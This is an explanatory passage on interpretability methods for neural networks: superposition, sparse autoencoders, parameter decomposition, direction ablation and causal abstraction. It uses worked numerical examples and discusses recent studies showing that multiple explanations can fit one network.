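The main reason to distrust single neurons as units is *superposition*, in which a network represents more *features* (properties of the input, such as whether the text is in French) than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of activity across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several patterns.

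Suppose two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, which rarely occur together. The network can assign the features directions 120° apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products and sets any negative result to zero.

| Feature present | Activations | Intact reading | Neuron 1 zeroed | Neuron 2 zeroed |
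|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | A = 1 | nothing | A = 1 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | B = 1 | B = 0.75 | B = 0.25, C = 0.25 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | C = 1 | C = 0.75 | B = 0.25, C = 0.25 |

The intact network reads every feature correctly. Zeroing neuron 1 destroys A and weakens the other two. Zeroing neuron 2 does not affect A but makes B and C indistinguishable. An experimenter who averages over prompts gets one number per neuron, which depends partly on how often each feature occurs in the prompts.

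### Features from sparse autoencoders

To recover the features, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder assigns a direction to each number and rebuilds the original vector by multiplying each direction by its number and adding the results. Training favours accurate rebuilding with few non-zero numbers. Researchers treat each number as the strength of one feature, and they ablate a feature by subtracting its strength times the feature's direction from the activations.

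In the example, a perfect autoencoder would give A a strength of 0 when only B is present, so ablating A would correctly change nothing. The interaction returns when A and B occur together. The activations are then (0.5, 0.87), and the later layer reads both features at 0.5. Ablating A raises the reading of B to 1, because the two patterns had been interfering. Ablating B, or both features, lowers the reading of B to 0. The joint loss in B's reading is therefore 0.5, while the separate losses from ablating A (−0.5) and B (0.5) sum to 0, so the interaction is +0.5.

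Features in different layers can also interact because later features depend on earlier ones. This may explain part of the shortfall Kendiukhov found when ablating autoencoder features together in Geneformer.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the vector a real autoencoder rebuilds differs from the original, which leaves an error term that no feature accounts for. If the model uses information in the error term, ablating features one by one will never reveal that information. A broad feature may also split into several narrow ones in a larger autoencoder.

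Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting in transcoders, a related tool that predicts an MLP's output from its input through a similar sparse list. They compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 available units, and the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. The function a researcher assigns to "one feature" may therefore depend on how many features the researcher allowed.

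### Small sets of neurons

Researchers can also treat groups of the original neurons and heads as units, as they do in circuit analysis. They find the members by patching or by estimating each one's effect, then mean-ablate either the whole group or everything outside it. But grouping doesn't guarantee independence, as the interaction between the name-mover heads and their backups showed.

Groups of neurons can still be better units than the argument from superposition suggests. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They scored each neuron's influence using a gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change, and kept the highest-scoring neurons. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour when the others were mean-ablated. Ablating those 200 removed nearly all of it, which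 means few neurons outside the circuit can have been acting as backups for this task.

The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the MLP's output vector, which sums the contributions of all its neurons. Using the separate neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A gradient method that holds parts of the nonlinear steps fixed eliminated the remaining difference in size. That method largely leaves out interactions when it ranks neurons, but the final tests used the original model with its interactions intact.

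Arora and colleagues then studied the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced 257 neurons in the chat version of the model and picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups, labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a single factor between −4 and 4.

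This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fitted the labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that small sets of neurons can carry identifiable steps of a computation, and that one neuron can play a consistent part across related questions. It is weaker evidence that the six groups are the whole mechanism, since the researchers chose 23 neurons from 257 by their descriptions. Multiplying an activation by −4 may also produce a value the neuron never takes, so some of the effects may come from spoofing. Steering the "state" group changed nothing. That group could be mislabelled, or other neurons could have supplied the same information,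 and steering it alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Pieces of the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues think researchers should divide the network's weights instead of its activations. They object that autoencoders and transcoders describe the results of computation rather than the weights and nonlinear steps that produce them. A transcoder is also a different kind of function from the MLP it imitates, and may be able to compute things that the MLP can't. It could therefore match the MLP's outputs while computing them differently.

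Their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, writes each weight matrix W as approximately a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ, summed over the pieces c

Each piece measures how strongly the incoming activations point in one direction, V_c, and outputs a proportional amount in another direction, U_c. To ablate a piece, the experimenter multiplies it by a number m between 0 and 1, where 0 removes it completely. The experimenter does not need to choose a replacement activation, but removing a piece can still give later layers an input they have never received.

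During training, a second network estimates how important each piece is at each token position, as a number g from 0 to 1. The value of m can then be anything from g to 1, so a piece with g = 1 must stay, while a piece with g = 0 can be partly or completely removed. The model's output should stay the same under any permitted mixture of ablations. Training uses random mixtures and *adversarial* ones, which an optimiser chooses to do as much harm as possible. Further terms in the training objective keep the number of important pieces small.

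The method requires robustness to any mixture because pieces can interact. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both changes nothing but removing only one does harm, so the method has to count both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that without this requirement, a decomposition could use a separate piece for every training prompt and reproduce every output, like a lookup table, but show nothing about how the model works.

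The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token position. Unlike transcoders, it used about the same number of pieces however many were available. In the attention layer they examined most closely, every piece of the query and key weights was spread over several heads, which suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit there. When the researchers trained each method on its usual objective, the pieces gave a better trade-off between accuracy and simplicity than transcoders, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective.

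The new units are imperfect. One is active on words associated with women but also in some scientific contexts. Keeping only the important units raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

The problem of interaction also returns, because supposedly unimportant pieces can together change the output substantially. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful mixture of these pieces, the divergence between the altered and original outputs was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, compared with about 67 when the researchers zeroed all the weight matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an optimiser can exploit slight interference from pieces that barely take part, but they acknowledge that they don't know how much robustness is enough.

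One of their examples shows how misleading a small circuit can be. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the pieces responsible, once with adversarial ablations and once without:

| Search method | Pieces found | Probability of "her" using only those pieces | Probability under adversarial ablation of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial ablations | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
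| With adversarial ablations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces are enough to produce the answer when everything else is off. But they can't suppress other pathways that favour different words, so the network fails to produce the answer when an optimiser leaves a harmful mixture of the other pieces partly on.

The effects of removing two pieces can also be nearly additive when measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). When the model has to close an angle bracket, it gives the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing one important piece lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. In log-odds, the separate losses are 1.86 and 1.32, and the joint loss is 3.22, which is close to their sum. In probability, the joint loss is 0.50 and the separate losses sum to 0.69, so the pieces seem to have an AND-like interaction, but this is because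 a probability of 0.158 has little room left to fall.

### Directions and whole layers

Other researchers, including Hendrycks and Hiscott, prefer to start from patterns across a whole layer. A simple way to find such a pattern is to subtract the layer's average activation on one kind of prompt, such as harmless requests, from its average on another, such as harmful ones. The experimenter scales the difference to a vector v of length 1, then ablates that direction by replacing the activation vector h with h − (v·h)v.

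Ablating a direction v removes everything along v, including the parts of other features that overlap with it. In the superposition example, A's direction is the same as neuron 1's axis, so ablating it has the same mixed effect as zeroing neuron 1. Patching a direction can also mislead, as in the subspace illusion.

An experimenter can avoid interaction completely by patching the whole residual stream after one layer, at every token position, because nothing then bypasses the patched unit. But the later layers then continue the donor run, so the experiment cannot show which part of the state mattered.

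### Matching a network to an algorithm

In *causal abstraction*, the researcher first proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables, then looks for the parts of the network that correspond to them. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if matching interventions on both always have the same result.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its hidden layer has two units, h₁ = x + y and h₂ = z, and its output is h₁ + h₂. One candidate algorithm first computes S = x + y and then adds z. Another first computes T = y + z and then adds x. Both give the right answer for every input, so only interventions can separate them. The table shows the run on (1, 2, 3) after the experimenter inserts values from a run on (4, 5, 7):

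| Inserted value | Output |
|---|---|
| First algorithm, S changes from 3 to 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Second algorithm, T changes from 5 to 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Network, h₁ changes from 3 to 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Network, h₂ changes from 3 to 7 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| Network, both units change | 9 + 7 = 16 |

Patching h₁ gives the same output as changing S for every pair of inputs, so the first algorithm fits. No choice of units gives the 13 that the second algorithm predicts, because h₁ has already merged x with y. In practice, researchers test many pairs of inputs and report the share on which the network's and the algorithm's outputs agree, called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

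In this approach, interaction is part of the hypothesis, because an algorithm specifies how its variables combine. It therefore predicts what will happen when an experimenter changes two of them together. If the algorithm contains an AND, the network should show an AND-like interaction, and a purely additive result would be evidence against the algorithm.

### Many explanations of one small network

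More than one explanation can pass such tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "*a* OR *b*, but not *a* AND *b*" or "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". The network was small enough that they could search the possible explanations extensively.

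They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then assigned logic gates to each circuit's neurons in every way that was consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 535.8 ways per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all. Next, they worked from algorithms to neurons, testing just two algorithms. Both could be matched to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways in total.

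As the networks' hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less of the network unused.

The 85 circuits are less troubling than they seem, because each only had to reproduce the network's outputs. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same units from the circuit and the full model, might reject many of them. Some of the 159 matches could also be true at the same time. If one neuron computes a value and a later neuron copies it, patching either one can produce a match to the same variable. But it is harder to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms fit the network, because the matches had already passed the intervention test.

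### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to neurons. If networks store features as directions, researchers first need a *map* from a layer's activations to new coordinates, each of which can mix many neurons. They can then match variables to these coordinates. The map must be reversible so that researchers can change one coordinate and convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

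Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if any reversible map is allowed. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in each layer.
- Some activation in each layer can produce any given output.
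- The network has enough room to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. Because every input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can recover the input from its activation. Because every output can be produced by some activation, the map can also supply one that makes the later layers give the output the algorithm requires, so the map carries out the algorithm's computation and the network only passes on the answer.

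In the three-number example, the second algorithm failed because the hidden layer had merged x and y, which breaks the second assumption. If the layer had kept all three numbers separate, both algorithms would have been easy to fit.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm they tested solves the IOI task with one variable, the order in which the names appear. When the maps were nonlinear, the algorithm perfectly fitted models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the maps must have supplied the solution.

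However, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. The maps the researchers trained did badly on test sentences containing names absent from the training sentences. A researcher can therefore expose at least some empty matches by testing them on new material.

### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. If features are directions, rotations and other linear maps should be enough to find them. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, a nonlinear map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. A good match with a linear map therefore depends on something the model has learned.

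Choosing a different unit requires an assumption about how networks store information. There is evidence that networks store some features nonlinearly, and researchers who allow only linear maps will miss those. If they allow more complicated maps, there is no agreed limit on how complicated the maps can be.

Linear maps can also seem to reveal mechanisms that a model doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a layer contains two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs into two groups and one that steers the output. A linear map can combine them into a single coordinate. Patching that coordinate turns the difference between the groups into a change in output, although the model never connects the two directions.

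They demonstrated this with a rule that English doesn't have, under which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". In the language model Pythia-1B, they found a linear map that made patching the subject's gender change the verb's number. The map was a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment to two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but the paper proves that rotations can also produce such false features, under stricter conditions.

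Adding two-digit numbers is a more realistic case. A plausible algorithm has a variable that records whether to carry a one. If an experimenter takes this variable's value from "18 and 11", which needs no carry, and inserts it into "27 and 64", the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find the variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map could. To test whether the model used the two coordinates the map had found, Sutter, Yao and colleagues ablated them. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% in the intact model and an average of 99.12% after ablating random pairs of directions.

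The ablation alone leaves some doubt because, as the paper acknowledges, self-repair could have hidden the loss. But the geometry supports the paper's conclusion. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up. The researchers could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which would make no sense if that signal were the model's own carrying mechanism.

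Restricting the maps therefore means a wrong algorithm can fail, but it doesn't ensure that only the right one passes. Two algorithms passed even when Méloux and colleagues matched them directly to neurons, without a map.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts the network's behaviour and lets them control it. This is reasonable as long as the surviving explanations agree about the interventions that matter. If one predicts that removing a unit will stop a dangerous behaviour and another predicts that it won't, a researcher has to remove the unit to find out, whichever units the explanations use.
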